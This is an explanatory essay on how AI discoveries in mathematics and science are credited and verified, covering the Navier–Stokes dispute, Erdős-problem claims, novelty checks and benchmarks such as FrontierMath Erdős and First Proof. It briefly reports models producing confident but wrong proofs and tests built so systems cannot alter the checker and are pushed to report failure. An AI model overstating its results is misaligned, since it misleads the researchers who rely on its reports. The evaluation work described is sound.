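Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the staff's role to that of a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The comparison fits if, as OpenAI says, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, because then the agents produced the mathematics and the staff affected which agents saw it.

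Another specialist could easily have made several of the staff's decisions. Fefferman's statement already lists the four versions of the problem, so dividing the agents among them took no special insight. Trying the Euler equations first is also a natural idea for anyone who knows the field. But non-specialists might not have thought of it, or recognised what the Euler result meant for the harder problem.

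Moving the agents to Navier–Stokes was also a decision to spend a lot of money. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimated that the text the agents generated on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or units of text, so its share was about $6.5 million. Few mathematicians could have spent that on a hunch. But funding bodies take similar financial risks on researchers, and they aren't considered the discoverers of what those researchers find.

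The agents have a stronger claim to the decisive work here than the AI systems in the other two cases, because they did the part that specialists had failed to do for decades. It is unclear how much they needed the steering. OpenAI's later release of 722 manuscripts, in October 2026, suggests that the model can often succeed without steering. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of those results came from one agent responding to one prompt. But those results answer other questions, and OpenAI chose a much more elaborate method for Navier–Stokes.

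### The people who were already close

OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to earlier published work on the problem. In 1934, the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but left open whether those solutions stay smooth. More recently, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing blowups in fluid equations with the help of outside forces. Their forces were rough, whereas Fefferman's statement requires smooth ones.

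Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, were also extending that programme at the same time. They had been working together for nearly a year in a personal collaboration, and used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In mid-August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, and they checked it in Lean a week later. Quanta Magazine reported that they published it on the night of 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI made its announcement.

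Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and says that language models helped him and Alpöge a great deal in carrying it out. Without OpenAI's swarm, Buckmaster and Alpöge would still have had their own AI tools and a promising route to Navier–Stokes, but without any AI they might have stayed at the slow pace of their first months.

OpenAI recognises that the pair were first with the forced Euler result. The dispute is over whether their unpublished work helped OpenAI, through the rumour or through their use of Codex.

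The rumour was wrong in an important respect, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem and not a Millennium one. It could still have been useful. Once people hear that someone has solved a problem, they know a solution is within reach and are readier to spend a lot of money on it. OpenAI says that the rumour and the improvement in its model led it to start the effort, and that the rumour had led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour therefore pointed to the right equations at some stage, but the public account does not give the date.

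If staff knew of the rumour before they moved the agents to Navier–Stokes, it may have influenced that decision, along with the agents' Euler result. It would matter more if they also knew that the pair were using an outside force. Buckmaster found it suspicious that the agents used one too, because hardly anyone else he knew of was taking that route. OpenAI replies that it tried every version of the problem in the official statement, including the two that allow a force, which would explain how the agents came to work on a forced blowup without a tip. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI first described the work as needing very little human input, and that details of how staff steered the agents emerged only as he asked questions.

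The pair kept drafts of the whole project in Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. "I was told the model did not look up user data," he said in a statement quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer." He stressed that he was not accusing anyone.

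OpenAI at first said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Zeynep Tufekci, whose New York Times column The Week's *Proof* summarises, doubted that the company could tell whether they had.

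OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler result needs no outside force while theirs does. This is reasonable evidence against simple copying, though it is weaker for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's result does use a force. It does not rule out a more general influence, such as a greater readiness to try a certain kind of construction. Without evidence that the drafts reached the model, the best reading is that two groups with similar tools were working on neighbouring problems, and that one began its search after hearing something about the other.

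The dispute damaged relations between the companies and mathematicians. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. They argued that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, a much broader concern than who deserves credit for one proof.

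By late November 2026, the proof had been verified in Lean, but the Clay Institute had not awarded the prize. The Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

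Some mathematicians think the more interesting question is still open. Many experts imagine the problem without an outside force, and Scientific American reported that some might regard the force as a loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup without an outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody else could fully verify the claim. The paper also came after OpenAI's proof, so it cannot show what they would have achieved if OpenAI had never started.

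### Records that would have settled the arguments

Most of the open questions in these cases are about facts that someone could have recorded. The table lists kinds of evidence and the questions each would answer.

| Evidence | Drug candidates | Enzyme system | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and logs | How much did specialists' prompts guide Robin's analysis? | What did the research brief contain, and how did the 19 reports compare? | Which ideas did staff pass on, and what did they know when they did so? |
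| Repeated runs | Do the same drugs come up each time? | Partly answered: ten further runs missed the pattern | Would a second swarm find a proof? |
| Runs without the human hints | Do the system's own top five do as well as the experts' five? | Would a model without the team's biology training notice the repeats? | Would the agents succeed without the Euler proof or the exchange of ideas? |
| Audit of the training data | Had the model already read proposals to use these drugs? | Did Mestre's conversations reach the model? | Did the drafts in Codex reach the model? |

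Prompts and logs are the easiest of these to provide, because the software produces them anyway. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge every prompt it had used. That would have helped them, but the rest of the field needs the same access. Logs also don't include what staff discussed among themselves, so staff have to record why they chose a problem or changed direction.

Repeated runs show how much of a success was luck. Anthropic did ten further runs, which made its result look less impressive, but other companies could follow its example. Repeating the Navier–Stokes search would cost millions of dollars. A smaller test could start just after the Euler result, give only some groups the ideas from other groups, and compare their progress.

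A training-data audit is the hardest to carry out. An auditor could search the data for passages from Mestre's conversations or Buckmaster's drafts, which would catch direct copies but might miss material that the company had summarised or rewritten. It would be better to give the same task to a version of the model whose training ended before the disputed work existed. This test suits the Navier–Stokes dispute because the pair obtained their forced Euler result on a known date in August. If an earlier model of similar ability also found the proof, the drafts written after that date would matter much less. An outside body would have to run the test, because the company has a stake in the result.

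On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Hindustan Times. Mathematicians can therefore have considerable confidence in the proof, even though nobody has read it in full, but the code does not show which ideas came from Alpöge, Claude or earlier papers.

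Feng and colleagues, who built the mathematics agent Aletheia, propose adding a "human-AI interaction card" to papers. The card is a short list of the important exchanges between the researchers and the system, and it points to the original prompts and outputs so that readers can check it. For Navier–Stokes, a card would show that the Euler proof went from one group of agents to another on the staff's instructions. But the researchers decide which exchanges were important, so the card's reliability depends on the full record of prompts and outputs.

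*Extremal Descendant Integrals on Moduli Spaces of Curves* (2025), by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, finds the largest and smallest values of certain numbers that describe families of geometric curves. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found the proof, and Claude drafted much of the text. Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human or AI writing and published prompts and conversation logs, so readers can see where an argument came from without relying on a press release.

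The labels show who wrote a paragraph, but not necessarily who had the idea in it, and readers need the logs to find that out. Reading the logs is practical for one mathematician's conversations with a few models, but OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, too many for any person to read. Another AI system would have to find the messages that mattered, and people would then need to check a sample of the ones it left out.

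## Whether a result is new or was already known

A full log can show that an agent came up with an idea during a project, but not that the idea was new. Someone may have published it years earlier in a paper that nobody on the project had read. That possibility is hard to rule out with language models, because companies train them on a large share of all published work.

### The doubts of early 2025

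In early 2025, Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AI agents, argued that language models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but had not produced any novel insights. Abram Demski, who works on similar questions, asked for counterexamples, meaning insights that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and were not available anywhere else.

The examples were hard to check. One came from an immunologist who was in awe of a model's idea for studying exhausted immune cells in tumours, but an expert can admire an idea without knowing whether someone has already published it. The bin-packing rule that Google DeepMind's system found in 2023 was arguably a better counterexample, though it came from lengthy trial and error.

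The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge had not made a discovery by connecting two facts. He thought that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition might help with another. Don Swanson's work on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was a discovery of this kind.

Others replied to Demski that a single example would prove little, because someone who gives a model strong hints and reads ten of its answers will probably find one that sounds right. They thought the important question was whether models could produce genuine insights about as often as human scientists do, and recognise them without help.

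Wyeth's claim no longer describes what models have done. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. It is very unlikely that an earlier disproof existed and was forgotten, because the problem is famous and mathematicians generally believed Erdős was right.

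The proof also answers Patel's question for mathematics, since it connected two distant areas. The evidence is weaker in medicine, where the support for the drug candidates from Robin and Co-Scientist comes from tests in cells.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new, but it is a less useful example than it seems. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he says he guided Claude towards the right approach. Without a readable account of the argument, nobody can tell which new ideas were Claude's.

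There is now some evidence about the rate of insights too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given its agents, or about 9%. Each solution took roughly three hours of computing on average. Nobody has a comparable figure for human mathematicians, who choose problems they think they can solve, but no human research group settles hundreds of open problems in a few weeks.

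Recognising the good answers still takes outside help. OpenAI selected which results to publish, and only 127 of the solved problems came with formal proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a shared sign error. A formal proof would have caught such an error, but it would not have shown whether the result was new.

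### What "solved" can mean

When an AI system returns a correct answer to an open problem, one of four things may have happened:

- It found an answer that someone had already published.
- It worked out an answer that, unknown to its users, someone had already published.
- It was the first to answer part of the problem.
- It was the first to answer all of it.

People have described all four as solving an open problem. Many of the disputed cases involve problems posed by Erdős, who left well over a thousand in his papers and letters. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that labels each one as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

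In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, and Mark Sellke used GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to search for existing solutions to problems on this website, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. The model found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had solved them itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

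The search was still useful. A paper that answers one of Erdős's questions may use different terms and never mention him, so an ordinary keyword search can miss it. GPT-5 also found partial progress on ten more problems and helped correct a misprint in the statement of another. Mathematicians who learn of these results can avoid spending months on a problem that is already solved, or start from the partial progress. The instrument view fits this work well, because GPT-5 did what a very good search engine would do.

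### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Two months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues distinguished the four outcomes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025, they ran their agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker marked 212 of the agent's answers as potentially correct.

Mathematicians could grade 200 of the answers and found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős intended it. The other 50 answered a different version, often a trivial one.

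| Outcome | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published answer | 5 | Problem 333, which Erdős had himself resolved in a 1977 paper |
| Rediscovered a known answer | 4 | Problem 1089, which an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles |
| Solved part of the problem first | 2 | Problem 654, in one of its two versions |
| Solved the problem first | 2 | Problem 1051, about when a certain infinite sum is irrational |

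People already knew nine of the 13 answers. Only four of the 700 problems, or about 0.6%, had produced anything that seemed new.

Problem 654 shows how simple a new answer could be. Take n points on a plane, with no four of them on a circle. Must at least one point have nearly n different distances to the others? Aletheia showed that the answer is no:

1. It put half the points on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives. It put the other half on the vertical axis, at powers of 3 and their negatives.
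2. A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would need two from each axis. A classical theorem then requires a power of 2 to equal a power of 3, which is impossible here.
3. Any point on one axis is equally far from a point on the other axis and from its mirror image. The n/2 points on the other axis therefore give only n/4 different distances.
4. The point's own axis adds fewer than n/2 more, so no point has as many as three-quarters of n.

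In other papers, Erdős added the condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

The experts thought none of the four new answers would make a research paper by itself. The answer to problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. Problem 1051 was the most interesting, and mathematicians working with Aletheia later generalised its solution in a paper.

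Searching the literature took Feng and colleagues the most time, though they had expected verification to be the hard part. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they and outside experts found earlier work, and none of the reductions came from a mathematical error. They describe the final count as an upper limit and think it plausible that people found the remaining four solutions years ago but left them unpublished because they seemed unimportant.

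This suggests that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Problem 397 is the clearest example. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be almost identical to one in a 2012 contest used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so some high-school students had probably solved it in the contest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records the match with the contest problem.

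### Copying without a trace

Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs on the four rediscovered answers and found no sign that it had taken them directly from the published solutions. It might still have learned them during training, perhaps from a text that repeated the original argument. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source.

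The term is a metaphor for a real problem. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better, but normally keeps no record of which text produced which ability. A model can therefore produce an argument whose source can't be traced. People also forget where they read things, but no mathematician has read more than a small fraction of the literature. Problem 397 is a plausible example, because solutions to contest problems circulate online.

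If an answer came from the training data, it is not evidence that a machine can make discoveries, and somebody else deserves the credit. The risk of losing credit already affects how some people work. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said Masullo had avoided AI partly because a model might use his ideas without due credit.

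### The Erdős problems by late 2026

On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved problem 333 and that no human had done so before. Within hours, another user pointed to Erdős's 1977 paper. Aletheia had already identified the problem as solved, but its developers had not yet published their results.

Barreto and his friend Liam Price had more success in January 2026, when they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. Tao called this a milestone because nobody could find the result in the literature, though people had proved similar results by similar methods.

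Terence Tao also maintained a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* counted its entries as they stood on 30 June 2026:

| What the record says about the AI's part | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Little human involvement, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human involvement, building on work already known | 37 |
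| Significant human involvement | 116 |
| Searching the literature | 77 |

The first two rows cover the 81 cases that looked new at the time. Comparable work turned up afterwards for 24 of them, about 30%. Four of the eight answers that Aletheia worked out itself turned out to be already known, though eight is too few to show a trend. The record includes partial and incorrect solutions, lists some problems in more than one row, and leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

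By August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. He then chose 68 open conjectures for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set meant to contain the hardest and most interesting ones left. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, many in OpenAI's release that month. Obscurity is a less likely explanation here, because Bloom required that a solution merit a paper in a high-level journal.

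Other totals are weaker evidence of discovery. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that the site has separate categories for known results and misstated problems. Many of the problems come from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures from that encyclopedia, found that the entries for 47% of them had no links or references. An answer to one of these may be new only because nobody had looked for it.

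*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists papers that claim to solve open problems with AI. It rightly treats the list as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of problems solved.

### A hypothesis about bacterial gene transfer

An unpublished finding in biology provided a test of whether AI could reach a result it could not have read. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI packs itself into a protein shell, but to enter a new cell it also needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phage tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so the researchers wondered why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species.

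Experiments by Penadés and his colleagues showed that cf-PICIs can use tails from different kinds of phage, which lets them enter different species. Before publishing this, the team gave Google's Co-Scientist some background and asked it to explain how cf-PICIs enter different species. Two days later, it returned its hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched their finding. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. News reports in February 2025 contrasted the two days with the decade or so the researchers had spent.

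Earlier literature already contained much of the answer. In 2023, the same group published *A Widespread Family of Phage-Inducible Chromosomal Islands Only Steals Bacteriophage Tails to Spread in Nature*. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that Co-Scientist's input included this paper. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

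This remaining step still had some value, because the researchers had not taken it immediately. In 2023, they thought that a cf-PICI could only use tails from a phage infecting the same cell, and they later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. A single match is not enough to tell whether Co-Scientist recognized that this restriction did not hold or overlooked it.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' decade is also misleading. The researchers had already discovered the elements, established that they occurred in many species and done the experiments that confirmed the answer when Co-Scientist proposed its hypothesis. Co-Scientist's work resembles Swanson's, except that Swanson also had to identify the question.

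### Whether the A-Lab's materials were new

Materials scientists may not know what they have made, which makes it harder to tell whether it is new. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix and heat powders, then measures the products with X-rays. Software interprets the measurements and chooses the next recipe. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

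Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The computer predictions used to choose the targets assumed that each metal had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but similar metals often share positions at random. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials.

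Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply supports the claim that the laboratory was autonomous more than the claim that its materials were new. The robots did choose and carry out experiments in a loop. But the software too readily identified its products as the target materials, and a literature search can't correct that error, because the researchers would be searching for the wrong material.

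### Borrowed ideas in AI-written papers

Research ideas are harder to check than proofs or materials, because an idea can be partly new. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing either to write ideas or to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

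Gupta and Pruthi got a less favorable result in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025) because they asked experts to look for sources. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents and found that 24% either paraphrased an existing paper's method or borrowed significantly from earlier work. The researchers checked these cases with the original papers' authors. Automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding such cases because the documents copied ideas but not their wording.

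The two studies are compatible, because an idea can seem new to a specialist who has not seen the source. The experts may also have missed some sources, so the true share could be higher than 24%.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found a similar weakness in The AI Scientist, which relied on simple keyword searches to judge whether its ideas were new. It labeled some well-established techniques as new, including one that splits a batch of training examples into smaller groups. Both studies tested systems from 2024, and later agents search the literature much more thoroughly.

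### Testing for novelty

One way to rule out copying is to check training dates. In August 2026, nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's set, and the latest published training cut-off among the models it had tested was June 2026. Epoch AI also ran its agents without internet access and gave them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. These models therefore could not have copied a recent solution.

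The models could still have learned an old solution that nobody had noticed. A cut-off date also doesn't show what private material the training data contained, which is the issue in Mestre's complaint about Anthropic's enzyme system. And the test stops working for later models, because their training data may include the published solutions.

Logs can show that an agent looked up the answer, but not what the model learned in training. They are also often unavailable. OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems it said they had solved.

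Experts can recognise an old result when it appears in unfamiliar notation or as a special case of a more general theorem. But they can also miss an earlier answer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully reviewed collection of research problems, dropped one after a second review found the answer in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's set, warns that experts may also need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. AI can help with the search. Barreto could have avoided his Christmas announcement by first asking a second agent to look for an existing answer to problem 333.

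Researchers can also withhold a result and see whether a system reaches it, as Penadés did. The eigenweights work began similarly, with a private test problem whose answer the mathematicians knew. As long as the answer has stayed private, a system can't copy it. But earlier papers may contain most of the answer, and people who know it may give hints when they write the question.

In a fairer version of the test, someone who does not know the result would write the question, and specialists outside the team would get the same question and papers. If the specialists reached the answer in an afternoon, the system's success would mostly show that the earlier papers had made it easy to find.

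## Tests whose problems and limits are set in advance

Withholding one result, as Penadés did, can show that a system reached an answer it had not read, but not how often it would succeed or how much it relies on people to choose its problems and sort through its answers. To measure those, someone has to set the problems, the number of attempts and the budget before the system starts, then report every outcome.

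### Why announced successes cannot measure autonomy

Suppose that two companies each announce that their AI system has solved an open problem without human help.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 1,000 | 2 |
| Problems solved | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Cost at $300 per attempt | $300,000 | $600 |
| Press release | "Our AI solved an open problem" | "Our AI solved an open problem" |

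A mathematician could give B's system a similar problem and reasonably hope for an answer. With A's system, she would almost certainly get nothing, or a wrong proof whose mistake she would have to find herself. She can't tell from the press releases which system she has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls announcements like these "a numerator without a denominator".

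People can also make a system look more capable by picking its best output. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being right, ten answers have about a 65% chance of including a correct one. An expert who reads all ten and publishes the correct one has done something the system couldn't do, but readers can't see that from the published proof. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can do this checking instead, but most sciences have no equivalent.

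The choice of problems also matters. Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao adds that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing and human help they used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

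Some companies have disclosed more. Google DeepMind published Aletheia's failures, Anthropic repeated its enzyme search, and OpenAI said roughly how many problems its October release drew on. But each company chose its own problems and decided when to report.

One announced success can still show that AI is able to do something at all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results such as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

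### Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems

Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős conjectures takes most of these choices away from the companies. Thomas Bloom picked the conjectures, and every model gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model works without human guidance, but it can run code, use algebra software and delegate work to copies of itself.

To succeed, the model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate checker, which the model can't alter, confirms that the proof establishes exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions.

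Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The whole GPT-6 Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which Epoch AI considers modest for an important open problem.

One of the two solutions concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points never share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if two were enough for every finite piece of it once a few links were removed. GPT-6 Astra showed that this is impossible if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the piece, because three colours are then enough for the whole network.

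Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, often with more money and a different set-up. These were less systematic, so they don't count towards the score. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (network colouring) | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
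| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Most of the other 63 problems also had two to five attempts, 172 in total, and all failed. So success depended much more on the problem than on luck. GPT-6 Astra was reliable on two of the problems, but someone who heard only about those would badly overestimate its chances on the rest.

Problem 1 shows why the limits have to be set in advance. The problem, which dates from 1931, is how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if every selection from it must have a different total. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about it during the official run. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI had tracked its spending at a cheaper model's rates. At the actual prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch AI left it out of the score. If Epoch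 AI had been free to set the limit afterwards, it could have reported three solutions instead of two.

The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it in Lean. Writing a proof in Lean is a large task. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the disproof relied on.

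The 3% figure also quickly became outdated as a measure of what AI could do. Epoch AI credits OpenAI's October release with solving many of the problems, but OpenAI did not work under the same limits, so its solutions can't be converted into a comparable score.

### First Proof

Unsolved problems may be impossibly hard or have no answer, so First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that their authors have solved but not yet published.

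In February 2026, the organisers posted the first batch of ten questions, drawn from their own research, and gave everyone a week to try them. None of the organisers had ties to AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). In the organisers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

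OpenAI entered a model it was still training and said that at least six of its answers were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but The Sociable reports that mathematicians with relevant expertise had worked with OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

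Selecting an attempt doesn't give a model any mathematical ideas, so OpenAI could have followed the rule about ideas and still made the model look more reliable than it was. The organisers had no way to measure the effect. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the entrants together solved at least six of the ten problems, but it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done.

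The organisers then took over the testing themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the new procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system that might keep the data.
2. They tried the problems on several models and dropped one that followed immediately from a published result. None of those models solved any of the final ten.
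3. First Proof ran each competing system on its own account. The system received all ten problems, had 24 hours, and got no further human input.
4. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two specialists read each answer.

The third batch, in October, used much the same procedure, with problems whose proofs were at most 12 pages long. It also deducted marks for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to report failure.

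| | February | May–June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Not verified | None during the run | None during the run |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Blind, by specialists | Blind, by specialists |
| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The bottom row takes the best answer from several systems, so it overstates how well any one of them did. First Proof (2026) also gives separate scores for October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that coordinates several commercial models, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none.

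GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's problems at under $4 each, but only 3% of Epoch AI's with a budget of up to $300 each. Lean accounts for some of the difference, but the problems themselves probably account for more. First Proof's problems have short proofs that mathematicians found during their ordinary research, while mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to solve most of Epoch AI's. A claim that a system "solves research problems autonomously" could refer to either kind.

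The time mathematicians needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict how hard it would be for the systems. One problem in the second batch, about random processes, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and a system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had solved a geometry problem in about two weeks, working a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

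### AI systems that do AI research

Mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Research on AI itself relies on experiments, so tests in that field depend more on whether experts find a paper convincing.

In 2025, Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist by submitting three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold and the other two did not. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as planned. Nature published an account of the system in March 2026.

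The judges were set in advance, but Sakana's staff chose the three papers they thought were best from a larger number that the system had written. Three papers are also too few to establish a success rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

Acceptance shows that a few specialists found a paper clear, plausible and interesting enough for that venue. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences, and Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Reviewers also rarely rerun experiments, so they might well miss false results like those Nihar Shah found in his tests.

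Reviewers also often disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that a system does good research, though a high acceptance rate over many papers would be much better evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues used more demanding judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from unpublished work and asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected the results in both cases. Repeating one case with another company's model produced much the same outcome.

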